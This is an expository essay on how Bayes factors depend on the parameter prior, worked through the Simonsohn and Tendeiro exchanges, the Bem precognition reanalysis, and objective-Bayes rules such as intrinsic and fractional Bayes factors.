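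Robert would rather give up the Bayes factor. He and his colleagues combine the two models into a mixture, in which each observation comes from H1 with probability α and from H0 otherwise, and then estimate α. They get a distribution for α instead of a single number. The analyst can put an improper prior on parameters that both models share. This avoids some of the trouble, but the analyst still needs a prior on α and is answering a different question unless α is exactly 0 or 1.

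Andrew Gelman objects to something similar in a dialogue on his blog (2017), where he says he dislikes what one paper is doing. One of the paper's two examples measures the support for the null hypothesis that Adam Sandler's films are profitable regardless of their quality, against the alternative that quality matters. No theory of the film business predicts how much quality should matter, so the prior on the size of the relationship can't express such a theory.

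### A vague prediction that came true

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn objects to the averaging itself in *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors* (2019). He imagines an economist, Milton, who predicts that a $4 rise in the minimum wage will raise unemployment by between 1% and 10%. Unemployment rises by 1%, and Milton is pleased, but a Bayesian colleague computes a Bayes factor with a uniform prior from 1% to 10% and tells him that the data support no effect.

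Suppose the estimate of 1% has a standard error of 0.5, which makes it just significant at the 5% level. The middle column below gives the Bayes factors for three predictions that Milton might have made. The right-hand column gives them for the same estimate from four times as much data.

| Milton's prediction | BF10, standard error 0.5 | BF10, standard error 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 4.4 | 930 |
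| 1% to 10% | 0.51 | 104 |
| −50% to +50% | 0.09 | 19 |

Simonsohn is right that, in the middle column, the observed effect lies within Milton's range and the Bayes factor still favors zero. He asks whether the estimate is consistent with the prediction, as most people would. But the Bayes factor depends on how probable the estimate was under the prediction, and Milton's uniform prior put eight-ninths of its probability on effects above 2%.

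But "supports the null" doesn't mean that Milton's prediction is false. A BF10 of 0.51 is very weak evidence, because the data are barely precise enough to distinguish 1% from 0. With more precise data, the same estimate supports Milton's prediction by about 100 to 1. Simonsohn says that the prediction of −50% to +50% would always come out false under a Bayes factor, but with the smaller standard error the Bayes factor supports even that prediction by 19 to 1.

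Vanpaemel's reply fits this case fairly well. If Milton thinks an effect of 1% is as likely as one of 9%, the uniform prior is his hypothesis and he deserves the low score. If he only meant that the effect would fall somewhere in the range, the uniform prior is his colleague's addition. Dienes, the psychologist who calls the parameter prior a "model", made a similar point about the original version of the example, in which Milton predicted 1% to 6% and the effect was 1.5%. He told Simonsohn that a sensible prior based on a normal distribution would slightly favor Milton. Simonsohn then changed the numbers in the example but kept his argument.

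His other complaint is about using effect sizes from other studies as stand-ins for what a theory leaves unspecified. He imagines being the first to study whether an arbitrary number, or "anchor", affects people's guesses about the length of rivers. The theory predicts that higher anchors lead to higher guesses, but not how much higher. So he borrows the average effect, 0.8 standard deviations, from studies of guesses about the height of doors. In his own study he finds an effect of 0.24 with a p-value below 0.0001, and he says that, going by the Bayes factor, he should accept the null.

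Whether it does depends heavily on how he borrows the 0.8. If the p-value is exactly 0.0001 and he uses 0.8 as the scale of a normal prior centred on zero, BF10 is about 140 in favour of an anchoring effect. To get strong support for the null, he would need a prior concentrated near 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the data favour the null by about 84 to 1. But that prior nearly rules out effects below 0.5, and few people would be so sure that anchoring is about as strong for rivers as for doors.

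The complaint still holds after the correction. A researcher who used the tight prior would have evidence against "anchoring works for rivers as it does for doors" but none against "anchoring works for rivers". Those who reply that the prior is part of the hypothesis agree with Simonsohn here. Their reply also rules out the usual way of reporting such results, which is to describe the prior in the methods section and conclude that the data support "no effect" over "an effect".

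Simonsohn is happier with likelihood ratios, in which the alternative is a single value, such as the smallest effect that the theory cares about.

### An exchange over eleven issues

In their 2019 review, Tendeiro and Kiers listed eleven issues with Bayes factors for point nulls, including sensitivity to the parameter prior. Tendeiro's *My Current Views Over the Bayes Factor* (2019) presents one of their examples, a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100 throws. They compute BF10 against a fair coin under four beta priors.

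| Parameter prior | BF10 |
|---|---|
| Beta(0.05, 0.05) | 0.09 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 |
| Uniform | 0.91 |
| Beta(3, 2) | 1.55 |

On the scale they use, the top row is "strong" evidence for a fair coin and the bottom row is weak evidence against one. Vanpaemel's reply works better for the top row than one might expect. Beta(0.05, 0.05) puts nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1, so it describes a coin that almost always lands on the same side. Sixty heads in 100 throws is strong evidence against that kind of coin, so a Bayes factor of 0.09 is reasonable.

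But analysts rarely choose a prior like Beta(0.05, 0.05) because they believe the coin almost always lands on the same side. It approximates a prior that some statisticians use to express ignorance, and it does little harm in estimation. In a test, however, it amounts to an extreme claim about the coin. An analyst who picks it to be neutral ends up testing a theory they didn't mean to propose.

van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers (2021), in *Advantages Masquerading as “Issues” in Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, answered that several of the eleven issues are really advantages. On sensitivity, they say that Bayes factors judge models by their predictions, and that the prior partly determines what those predictions are. This is Vanpaemel's argument. But Tendeiro (2021), in *Different perspectives on the Bayes factor*, sets it beside other passages from the same article. In one, van Ravenzwaaij and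 Wagenmakers recommend recomputing the result under other priors. In another, they say that many researchers may regard default Bayes factors as less open to human bias than informed ones. They also write that a default Bayes factor, "however blindly applied", is usually better than none.

Tendeiro picked these passages as an opponent, but the tension between them is real. If the prior states what a theory predicts, then a prior applied blindly does not express anyone's theory. It is hard to defend a Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior because priors carry content, and also defend using a default prior for that same Bayes factor because it keeps personal content out.

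Van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers argue that the choice of prior matters less than people fear. In an extract in Bayesian Spectacles' *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated*, they address the common complaint that a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.707 is too wide, since half its weight lies on effects larger than 0.707. Suppose a second researcher cuts off that half. The density of the rest doubles, so if the data point to a small effect, the marginal likelihood of H1 at most doubles. If the first researcher gets a BF10 of 3.5, the second can't get more than 7. They check this on a data set called "Kitchen Roll", where the ratio of the two Bayes factors is 1.997. Predicting the direction of an effect in advance can increase the Bayes factor by as much.

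Their arithmetic is right for that particular cut, but the limit of 2 comes from removing half of the prior's weight. A researcher who expects effects of 0.1 or 0.2 will remove much more than half, and knowing the direction gives a further gain. The factor of 2 also applies to each effect tested, so it multiplies across experiments with separate effects.

Tendeiro and Kiers (2022) defended their original points in *On the white, the black, and the many shades of gray*. Tendeiro summarized that rejoinder as arguing that there is no such thing as "the" alternative hypothesis that an effect differs from zero, because a prior always goes with it. This matches Vanpaemel's view. By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that the prior belongs to the model, but they still disagreed about whether researchers should let software supply it. Tendeiro and Kiers have the stronger argument on that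 question, because their opponents' best defence of sensitivity to the prior depends on researchers having thought about their priors.

### Bem's precognition experiments

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, which he presented as evidence that people can sense the future. He took four familiar psychological effects and ran them backwards. Rehearsing a list of words helps people recall it, for example, so in one experiment participants took the recall test first and rehearsed afterwards. In the first experiment, 100 people guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or the right of a screen before the computer had placed it. For erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time, significantly better than chance. Bem reported significant results in eight of the nine experiments.

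In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) argued, among other things, that p-values overstate the evidence. They reanalysed ten of Bem's tests with a Bayes factor. They used a Cauchy prior with scale 1, centred on zero, for the effect size under H1, explaining that they did not feel qualified to make more specific assumptions about psychic powers. One test gave "substantial" evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six were close to neutral. They stressed that they had not chosen priors to get the result they wanted, since the Bayes factor doesn't depend on the prior odds and they had used the default prior for the effect size.

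*Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, by Bem, Utts and Johnson, replied that the default prior was itself a strong claim. Utts and Johnson are Bayesian statisticians, and Johnson had co-written one of the articles on which the reanalysis relied. The standard Cauchy puts 57% of its weight on effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more in either direction (1 − (2/π) arctan(0.8) = 0.57), and 6% on effects above 10. In Experiment 1, participants' hit rates had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.8 would mean a hit rate of about 60%. Bem and colleagues remark that if effects were that large, nobody would be arguing about whether psi exists.

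They proposed a normal prior centred on zero with 90% of its weight on effects smaller than 0.5, which implies a scale of 0.304. They based it on typical effects in psychology and on earlier psi research, including a meta-analysis of telepathy studies that found an average effect of about 0.18. The table shows BF10 for each experiment under both priors.

| Experiment | Cauchy, scale 1 | Normal, scale 0.304 |
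|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| Product | 0.632 | 13,669 |

Bem and colleagues merged the two tests from Experiment 6 into one, and the rest of the Cauchy column matches the reciprocals of the figures from Wagenmakers and colleagues. The two products are also correct, allowing for rounding. The narrower prior makes every Bayes factor except the ninth about three times as large, so the product of all nine is about 21,600 times as large.

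#### Was the sceptics' conclusion robust?

Wagenmakers and colleagues had tried other priors in an online appendix and reported that for a wide range of them the evidence was "either nonexistent or negligible". Bem and colleagues objected that the appendix considered only diffuse Cauchy priors. They calculated a combined Bayes factor of 1,964 using a Cauchy prior that puts 90% of its weight on effects below 0.5.

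The sceptics wrote a rebuttal but never submitted it. Wagenmakers explains in Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* that the journal had had enough of the discussion by then, so he posted the rebuttal online. According to its abstract, a robustness analysis had confirmed their sceptical conclusions, and their arguments still held after they clarified their procedure.

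For single experiments, they were mostly right. With a normal prior centred on zero, the formula for the most favourable scale gives a BF10 of at most about 6 for each of the first eight experiments and about 12 for the ninth. So with a prior of that shape, only the ninth experiment can pass 10, where "strong" evidence begins on the scale that both papers use. But a Bayes factor of 5 is already more than "negligible". For the combined experiments, they were wrong if we accept the assumptions that Bem and colleagues used to combine the results. The product of the Bayes factors is below 1 with the default prior and in the thousands with priors that allow only ordinary effects.

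But the narrower prior isn't robust either. A normal prior twice as wide reduces the product from 13,669 to about 200. Bem and colleagues say that modest changes to their prior left their conclusions unchanged, and this result is compatible with that, since 200 is still strong evidence. But their own sources could justify the wider prior. Two of the average effect sizes they cite for psychology, 0.21 and 0.26, are correlations, and in a comparison of two equal groups a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. Their prior gives effects of at least that size a probability of only 16%.

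#### Which hypothesis was precognition?

If the prior is part of the hypothesis, these numbers don't contradict each other, because each is for a different version of precognition. The table below applies five versions to Experiment 1. The first and fourth Bayes factors come from the two papers, and the others are calculated from the same data.

| What people could do if precognition existed | Parameter prior | BF10 |
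|---|---|---|
| Score above or below chance, often by a huge margin | Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.6 |
| Score above chance, often by a huge margin | Upper half of that Cauchy | 3.3 |
| Score slightly above or below chance | Normal, scale 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Score above or below chance by an ordinary margin | Normal, scale 0.304 | 4.9 |
| Score above chance by about 0.3 | Normal, mean 0.3, SD 0.15, positive only | 12 |

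Van Dongen and colleagues list the last prior among the informed priors that psychologists have used. The second prior takes account of the direction of the effect, which Bem and colleagues set aside in their main calculation. Bem's hypotheses were directional, but the sceptics' prior treats scoring below chance as equally good evidence of precognition. Restricting the Cauchy to positive effects, with its width unchanged, nearly doubles most of the nine Bayes factors and raises their product from 0.632 to about 260. Of all the features of the two priors, the direction is the most defensible as part of the theory, because Bem had stated it.

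The sceptics also used information about the size of the effect elsewhere in their article. To argue that precognition is improbable, they calculated that a gambler who could foresee roulette colours 53.1% of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million. Since casinos make money, they concluded that the effect, if it exists at all, either doesn't operate in casinos or is too small to overcome the house's advantage. A gambler breaks even at a success rate of 51.4%, which is an effect of about 0.11 with the spread in Experiment 1. A sceptic who accepts this argument should expect precognition, if real, to be a tiny effect. The third row is closer to that expectation than the first.

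Replication Index's *Wagenmakers’ Default Prior is Inconsistent with the Observed Results in Psychologial Research* (2016) provides an empirical check. If half of real effects were larger than one standard deviation, as the scale-1 Cauchy implies, researchers would often observe effects that large. By Gronau and Wagenmakers's own method of scoring priors, the narrower prior also predicted Bem's nine results about 21,600 times as well as the Cauchy did (13,669 / 0.632). The limit Robert pointed out doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a single parameter, and here nine effects each provide evidence about the prior. Someone who gave the narrower prior only a 1% chance of being the right description of psi, and the Cauchy 99%, would get a combined Bayes factor of 137.

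#### One effect or nine

Multiplying the Bayes factors also assumes that, under H1, each of the nine experiments has its own true effect, drawn separately from the prior. Bem and colleagues state this assumption openly. Replication Index's *Why Wagenmakers is Wrong* (2018) instead pools the experiments, treating the 1,170 participants as a single sample with an average effect of 0.197 and a t statistic of 6.73.

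If all nine experiments measured one true effect, the Bayes factor for precognition would be around 100 million with the scale-1 Cauchy prior and around 350 million with the narrower normal prior. The width of the prior then changes the Bayes factor by a factor of about 3.5, while assuming a shared effect changes the Cauchy result by a factor of more than 100 million. Bem's experiments tested four different effects, some of them twice or more, so neither one shared effect nor nine separate effects is quite right. Which assumption is closer depends on how precognition works, and no theory of precognition settles that.

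Assuming a single effect, Wagenmakers and colleagues estimated that about 2,000 future participants, performing as in Experiment 1, would give a BF10 of about 10^24, enough to overcome their illustrative prior probability of 10^−20 for precognition. They were ambivalent about combining Bem's experiments, because a pooled result might reflect only the share of experiments with biased or exploratory analyses.

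Experiment 1 tested erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones produced an effect. Bem and colleagues answer the general charge of exploration by pointing out that four of the nine experiments replicated others in the set. But if Bem looked at many outcomes and reported the best, the data are more probable under the null than the formula assumes, and every Bayes factor in the tables is too high. No choice of prior on the effect size fixes that. A sceptic can also remain unconvinced without using a wide prior. With prior odds of 10^−20, even the factor of 13,669 leaves the probability of precognition at about 10^−16. That doubt belongs in the prior odds, where readers can see it and replace it with their own.

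### When the theory is silent about size

The reply is right that sensitivity to the parameter prior isn't an error in the Bayes factor. Each Bayes factor in Bem's case is the right answer to a definite question, and an analyst who reported the same one for tiny and enormous psychic powers would be missing a difference between the hypotheses. The reply also implies that conclusions should be about the hypothesis together with its prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues had evidence that a hypothesis on which psychic effects are often enormous didn't predict Bem's data better than the hypothesis of no effect, but they concluded that the data didn't support precognition.

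But the reply doesn't determine which prior to use. Both teams would have described their hypothesis as "precognition exists", which doesn't specify a distribution of effect sizes. Calling the prior part of the hypothesis turns a disagreement about how to measure evidence into one about what the hypothesis is. This helps, because people can then argue about casinos and earlier experiments. Bem and colleagues take this attitude when they write that readers who disagree with their prior are free to disagree with their conclusions. But a Bayes factor computed under one side's prior still can't settle the disagreement as a neutral measure of the data.

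When a theory doesn't predict the size of an effect, the analyst can borrow sizes from similar effects, as Bem and colleagues did. The Bayes factor then tests the theory together with the assumption that the effects are similar, and a low value may count against only the assumption. Hoijtink, van Kooten and Hulsker proposed instead setting the prior's scale by calibrating Bayes factors according to how often they mislead. Morey, Wagenmakers and Rouder objected that nobody should use Bayes factors calibrated that way. Their objection fits the view of the prior as a hypothesis, because a scale chosen to give good error rates describes the test rather than the effect.

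The analyst can also test only what the theory does predict. Comparisons of direction or order hardly depend on the prior's scale. Hoijtink (2022) also finds this in *Prior sensitivity of null hypothesis Bayesian testing*. For Experiment 1, the data favour "above chance" over "below chance" by roughly 140 to 1 with the Cauchy prior and 100 to 1 with the narrower one, so the two teams would nearly agree.

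This doesn't help with the question that divided them. The sceptics thought the effect was exactly zero, not that people sense the future and get it wrong. To test an effect of zero against "above chance", somebody has to say how far above chance people would score if precognition were real.

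## Rules for setting priors without personal judgement

When a theory doesn't predict the size of an effect, analysts with different expectations compute different Bayes factors from the same data. Some Bayesian statisticians try to prevent this with a public rule for choosing the parameter prior, so that everyone who follows the rule gets the same Bayes factor. They call this approach objective Bayes. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection*, explain that "objective" means only that the priors are not subjective and that statisticians choose them by convention, based on the models being compared. They add that more than 30 years of proposals had produced no agreement on which rule is best.

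### Jeffreys's conditions and the default t-test

Many of the rules go back to Jeffreys, who asked how a Bayes factor should behave in extreme cases and looked for priors that make it behave that way. Gronau, Ly and Wagenmakers (2017), in *Informed Bayesian T-Tests*, explain two of Jeffreys's conditions for the t-test, which asks whether two groups have different means when nobody knows how much individual measurements vary. The effect size δ is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, and H0 sets it to zero. Both hypotheses share the overall mean and the standard deviation and give them the same improper prior, so the result depends on the prior for δ:

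BF10 = ∫ T(t | δ) p(δ | H1) dδ / T(t | 0)

Here T(t | δ) is the probability density of the observed t statistic if the true effect size is δ. The analyst supplies the t statistic, the group sizes and the prior on δ.

Jeffreys's first condition, predictive matching, requires the Bayes factor to be exactly 1 when the data can't distinguish the hypotheses. This happens with one measurement in each group, because nobody can tell whether the difference between the two is large without knowing how much measurements vary. Any proper prior that is symmetric about zero meets the condition in this case.

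The other condition, information consistency, is that an infinite t statistic should give an infinite Bayes factor. Jeffreys wanted this to hold when the measurements within each group are identical but the groups differ. With a normal prior, the Bayes factor stays finite. In the one-group version, with a normal prior of scale 1, three identical measurements that differ from the null value give a BF10 of only 4, and five give 36. For such data, the likelihood keeps growing as δ grows, so its average over the prior is infinite only if the prior's tails are heavy enough. For the smallest samples, the tails must be so heavy that the prior has no mean. Jeffreys chose the Cauchy distribution, which has this property.

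Neither condition determines the scale, which is why Robert objected to Jeffreys's choice of 1. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, call the Cauchy density "a solution", and Gronau and colleagues note that any scale satisfies predictive matching. The conditions mainly constrain the prior's symmetry and far tails, which matter for samples of two or three. They don't determine its width, which affects almost every test of a point null.

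Breaking the conditions also does little harm in practice. Gronau and colleagues worked with a social psychologist on a prior for a study of whether holding a pen in a smile-like position makes cartoons seem funnier. The prior is centred on an effect of 0.35 with a scale of about 0.1, so it isn't symmetric about zero. For completely uninformative data it gives a Bayes factor of 0.98 or 1.02 instead of 1.

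Rouder and colleagues (2009) based a default t-test for psychologists on the Cauchy prior. They considered a scale of 1 usually reasonable, but *Using the ‘BayesFactor’ package, version 0.9.2+* gives the default as √2/2, or 0.707. Gronau and colleagues call this value the current standard in psychology. For small effects in large samples, reducing the scale from 1 to 0.707 multiplies BF10 by up to 1.41. For Bem's first precognition experiment, the same change raises BF10 from 1.64 to about 2.2.

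A shared default prior makes results comparable, because no laboratory can choose its own prior to suit its result. When 17 laboratories repeated the pen experiment, the same one-sided default test favoured no effect in all 17, and by more than 3 to 1 in 13.

### One observation's worth of information

Another rule is to use the unit-information prior, which Kass and Wasserman discussed in 1995. This is a normal distribution centred on the null value that carries as much information as one observation. If measurements have a standard deviation of 1, one measurement estimates μ with a standard error of 1, so the prior's width τ is also 1. For 50 measurements with z = 2, BF10 is then 0.99.

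The rule still requires a decision about what counts as one observation. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applies it to the standardised difference between two groups. With n people split equally, the standard error of that difference is about 2/√n, so a prior with the information from one person has a scale of 2. The t-test formula of Gronau and colleagues uses an "effective sample size" of 1/(1/n1 + 1/n2), and a prior with one unit of effective sample size has a scale of 1. Both priors follow the rule, but for a small effect in a large study, BF10 is about twice as large under the narrower one.

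The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, seems to avoid the prior altogether. It comes from an approximation for large samples, which O'Hagan derives. When H1 has one more parameter than H0:

2 ln BF10 ≈ 2 ln(L1/L0) − ln n + a

L1 and L0 are the probabilities of the data at the best-fitting values under each hypothesis. The last term, a, contains the height of the prior at the best-fitting value and stays roughly constant as n grows. The BIC omits this term, which for a normal mean gives BF10 ≈ exp(z²/2)/√n, or 1.04 in the example.

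But leaving a out amounts to assuming that it is zero, which is true for a small effect when the prior is the unit-information prior. The BIC sets c, the arbitrary constant in the formula for a flat prior, to 0.40, the height of the unit-information prior at its centre. An analyst who reports a Bayes factor from the BIC has therefore chosen a prior with τ of about 1, perhaps without knowing it.

Hoijtink, van Kooten and Hulsker (2016), in *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, object that nobody has explained why a prior should contain as much information as one person's data. The objection is fair, because one observation is an easy amount to agree on but has no connection to the likely size of effects.

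### Seven criteria for a prior

Bayarri and colleagues instead listed the properties, many going back to Jeffreys, that statisticians had required of objective priors, and asked how far those properties determine the prior.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Basic | The prior on the tested parameters is proper, and not so wide that almost all its weight is outside any believable range |
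| Model selection consistency | If one of the models is true, its posterior probability goes to 1 as data accumulate |
| Information consistency | If a model's best fit becomes infinitely better than the null's at a fixed sample size, its Bayes factor goes to infinity |
| Intrinsic prior consistency | If the prior depends on the sample size, it settles down to a fixed proper prior as the sample grows |
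| Predictive matching | The smallest usable data set gives a Bayes factor of 1, or close to it |
| Measurement invariance | Changing the units of measurement doesn't change the result |
| Group invariance | If shifting or rescaling the data leaves the form of every model unchanged, averaging over the prior preserves this |

They regard predictive matching as the most important of these, because errors in the scale of the prior multiply across parameters. If the scale is off by a factor of 2 for each of 50 parameters, the Bayes factor changes by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15.

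They then applied the criteria to choosing which variables to include in a regression. Group invariance and predictive matching lead to the usual improper prior on the shared parameters and to a prior on the tested coefficients that is centred on zero and scaled by the standard deviation of the errors. Within that family they favour mixtures of normal distributions, partly because these give Bayes factors in closed form. They propose a "robust prior" with three settings, a, b and ρ.

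The criteria narrow the choice of a, b and ρ but don't fix their values. Information consistency requires a to be at most 1/2, and they choose 1/2, which gives tails like those of Jeffreys's Cauchy. Because b hardly affects the results, they pick the value that is easiest to compute with. They call ρ, which controls the width of the prior, "the most difficult choice to make". The criteria only require it to be a constant of at least 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of coefficients. They choose a value slightly above this minimum, arguing that one extra observation shouldn't provide much evidence and that their choice matches a unit-information prior in a simple case.

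Choosing a prior by these seven criteria is more disciplined than picking a convenient distribution. It also excludes some earlier proposals, including a popular prior under which the posterior probability of a true null doesn't go to 1 as data accumulate. But the prior's width still depends on a judgement about how much one observation should count for, and the basic criterion requires someone to decide what range is "believable".

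### Using part of the data to set the prior

The methods in the next group start from an improper prior and let some of the data make it usable. The analyst sets aside a training sample, uses it to turn the improper prior into a proper posterior, and computes the Bayes factor for the remaining data with that posterior as the prior. This is the partial Bayes factor from the discussion of combining studies, and the rule for multiplying batches gives it directly:

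BF10(rest | training) = BF10(all the data) / BF10(training)

The arbitrary constant c appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For a normal mean with standard deviation 1 and a flat prior, one measurement is enough for training. If its value is x, the partial Bayes factor is:

BF10 = exp[(z² − x²)/2] / √n

With z = 2 and n = 50, the Bayes factor is 1.04 after training on a measurement of 0 and 0.14 after training on a measurement of 2. Training removes the constant, but the Bayes factor now depends on which measurement the analyst picks.

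#### The intrinsic Bayes factor

Berger and Pericchi average the partial Bayes factor over every possible training sample of the smallest usable size, which gives the intrinsic Bayes factor. If the 50 measurements are spread like a typical normal sample, the average is about 0.72.

An average of Bayes factors isn't itself a Bayes factor, and O'Hagan shows the problem this causes using 15 measurements published by Charles Darwin, two of which are far below the rest. After rescaling the data, O'Hagan tests whether their mean is 1. The Bayes factor for the null ranges from 3.85 to 48,968, depending on which measurement is used for training. The largest value comes from training on the most extreme measurement, which makes the expected mean under H1 −3.35, far from the rest of the data. The average of the 15 Bayes factors for the null is 3,364. Averaging the 15 Bayes factors for the alternative,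 as Berger and Pericchi recommend, and then inverting gives 6.62 in favour of the null. The geometric average is 20.8.

An ordinary Bayes factor for H0 over H1 is always the reciprocal of the one for H1 over H0, so it doesn't matter which one is computed. Berger and Pericchi's recommendation avoids the worst result, but it isn't always clear which model is more complex, as the recommendation requires. The intrinsic Bayes factor also depends on how spread out the measurements are, even when the standard deviation is known and the sample mean contains all the information about μ.

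Later work replaces the average over real training samples with a single prior, called the intrinsic prior. Consonni, Forster and La Rocca (2013), in *The Whetstone and the Alum Block*, describe it as a mixture of posteriors, one for each training sample possible under the null hypothesis. For the normal mean, an imaginary measurement x comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. Updating the flat prior on x gives a normal distribution centred on x, and averaging over x gives a normal prior with τ = √2. BF10 is again 0.72, but this time it is an actual Bayes factor and therefore coherent.

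The analyst still has to choose the number of imaginary measurements, t, which for the normal mean amounts to choosing τ. The same calculation gives τ = √(2/t), so two imaginary measurements give τ = 1 and eight give τ = 0.5, for which BF10 is 1.73. Consonni and colleagues point out that the usual choice, the smallest usable sample, has no formal justification.

#### The fractional Bayes factor

O'Hagan avoids choosing a training sample by using a fraction of the whole likelihood. A training sample of m measurements out of n has roughly the likelihood of the full data raised to the power b = m/n. The fractional Bayes factor therefore divides each hypothesis's marginal likelihood by the average of its likelihood raised to the power b:

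BF10(b) = [∫ P(D | θ) p(θ) dθ / ∫ P(D | θ)^b p(θ) dθ] / [P(D | H0) / P(D | H0)^b]

For the normal mean with a flat prior of weight c, the first integral is c√(2π/n) times the maximum of the likelihood, and the second is c√(2π/(nb)) times that maximum raised to the power b. The constant cancels, and the ratio of the maximum to the null's likelihood is exp(z²/2), so:

BF10(b) = √b × exp[(1 − b) z²/2]

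With z = 2, n = 50 and b = 1/50, the fractional Bayes factor is 1.00. It depends on the data only through their mean, and outliers cause no special trouble. For Darwin's measurements it favours the null by 3.81 to 1.

The method is also less sensitive to very wide priors. With normal priors of scale 1.5, 10 and 100, the ordinary BF10 in this example is 0.68, 0.10 and 0.010, while the fractional Bayes factor with b = 1/50 is 1.19, 1.01 and 1.00. Widening the prior lowers both integrals by about the same factor, so the change cancels. For this reason, O'Hagan suggests using fractional Bayes factors even with proper priors.

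The analyst now has to choose b. O'Hagan proposes the smallest usable fraction if the analyst has little worry about a misspecified prior, 1/√n if the worry is serious, and (ln n)/n for cases in between. O'Hagan argues that this is an improvement because the constant c could give any answer, whereas b gives a bounded range that will "almost always lie on one side of 1". For 50 measurements with z = 2, the three choices give Bayes factors of 1.00, 2.09 and 1.77. But for 5,000 measurements with z = 2.5, they give 0.32, 2.59 and 0.93, so the direction of the evidence depends on b.

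For the normal mean, the fractional Bayes factor equals an ordinary Bayes factor whose prior is normal, centred on zero, with variance τ² = (1/b − 1)/n. Setting the fraction b to 1/n gives a τ of almost exactly 1. Setting it to 1/√n gives τ = 0.35 with 50 measurements and 0.12 with 5,000.

Because the implied prior changes with the sample size, multiplying the Bayes factors for successive batches no longer gives the Bayes factor for all the data. If the 50 measurements arrive in two batches of 25 with the same mean, and b = 1/√n, the first batch gives a Bayes factor of 1.00. Updating on the second batch multiplies this by 1.92, for a total of 1.91, but recalculating the fractional Bayes factor from all 50 gives 2.09. O'Hagan accepts that the analyst must start the calculation again whenever new data arrive. The discrepancy is small here and may not matter to someone who analyses a finished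 data set once. But Wagenmakers's argument that Bayes factors must be sensitive to the prior relies on coherence between batches, so a defender of this method can't use that argument.

Consonni and colleagues also object that the method implicitly uses a prior that depends on the data. Its fractional posterior, which serves as the prior, is centred on the observed mean.

### Bayes factors from test statistics

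*Bayes factors based on test statistics* (Johnson, 2005) removes most of the priors by modelling only the test statistic, such as z, t or χ², instead of the individual measurements. Under the null hypothesis, a standard test statistic has a known distribution with no free parameters, so no prior is needed. Under the alternative, a single number controls how far the statistic tends to fall from the values expected under the null. The analyst can set that number based on what effect size would be important, or use the value that best fits the data.

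Setting the prior's parameter to the value that best fits the data gives an upper limit on the Bayes factor. For a z statistic, this limit equals the largest Bayes factor that any normal prior centred on zero can give, which is 2.24 when z = 2. Johnson says that reporting this maximum is objective but generally prefers to set the parameter subjectively.

Calculating a Bayes factor from the test statistic alone can lose little information. For a table relating the blood groups of 707 stomach cancer patients to the site of the cancer, the χ² statistic alone gives a maximum Bayes factor against independence of 2.97. Two much more elaborate models of the full table give maxima of 3.02 and 3.06.

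Johnson also compares rules on a small data set with 13 observations and four possible explanatory variables, testing each of 15 smaller regressions against the full one. Two versions of the intrinsic Bayes factor, a Bayes factor based on Cauchy priors, and a test-based one with a fixed scale favor the same model in all 15 cases, but often differ in how strongly. The four Bayes factors against the regression with only the third variable are 22,842, 52,084, 11,494 and 3,318. A reader would reject that regression under any of them, but a 16-fold difference would matter if the evidence were closer to even.

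Johnson acknowledges that the method can be incoherent across models. The Bayes factor for model A over model B need not equal the one for A over C multiplied by the one for C over B, because each comparison may use a different statistic. Fixing the scale relative to the standard error also makes the prior narrower as the sample grows. If the prior's standard deviation is three standard errors, as in the fixed-scale version above, the Bayes factor in favour of the null for a normal mean can never exceed 3.2, however many measurements there are.

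### Choosing the scale by error rates

Hoijtink, van Kooten and Hulsker propose calibrating the prior scale τ by error rates. They call a Bayes factor well calibrated if it favours the null when the null is true as often as it favours the alternative when the effect has some particular size. In simulated experiments with 100 participants and normal priors centred on zero, the calibrated τ was 0.125 for a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, 0.225 for 0.25, and 0.90 for 0.4. With τ = 1, the Bayes factor almost always favours the null when the null is true, but favours the alternative only about 45% of the time when the true effect is 0.2.

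They applied this to Bem's first experiment. BF10 is 2.10 with τ = 1, 3.79 with τ = 0.5 and 5.27 with τ = 0.225, the scale calibrated for effects of about the size Bem and colleagues considered typical of psychology. They also propose replacing verbal labels for Bayes factors with the probability that a Bayes factor of a given size points to the right hypothesis. On that basis, they say the experiment gives a 95% probability that psi exists, but they warn against taking this as support for psi because of other criticisms of Bem's work. A simpler problem is that the 95% assumes prior odds of 1, because they simulated equal numbers of experiments with and without an effect.

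Morey, Wagenmakers and Rouder objected that choosing τ to fix the error rates amounts to a significance test. For a given sample size, BF10 exceeds 1 whenever the t statistic passes some threshold, so choosing τ means choosing that threshold. In their rejoinder, Hoijtink and colleagues list three criticisms: that calibration imposes an arbitrary measure of evidence on the data, that calibrated Bayes factors are inconsistent, and that for some sample sizes no value of τ gives equal error rates.

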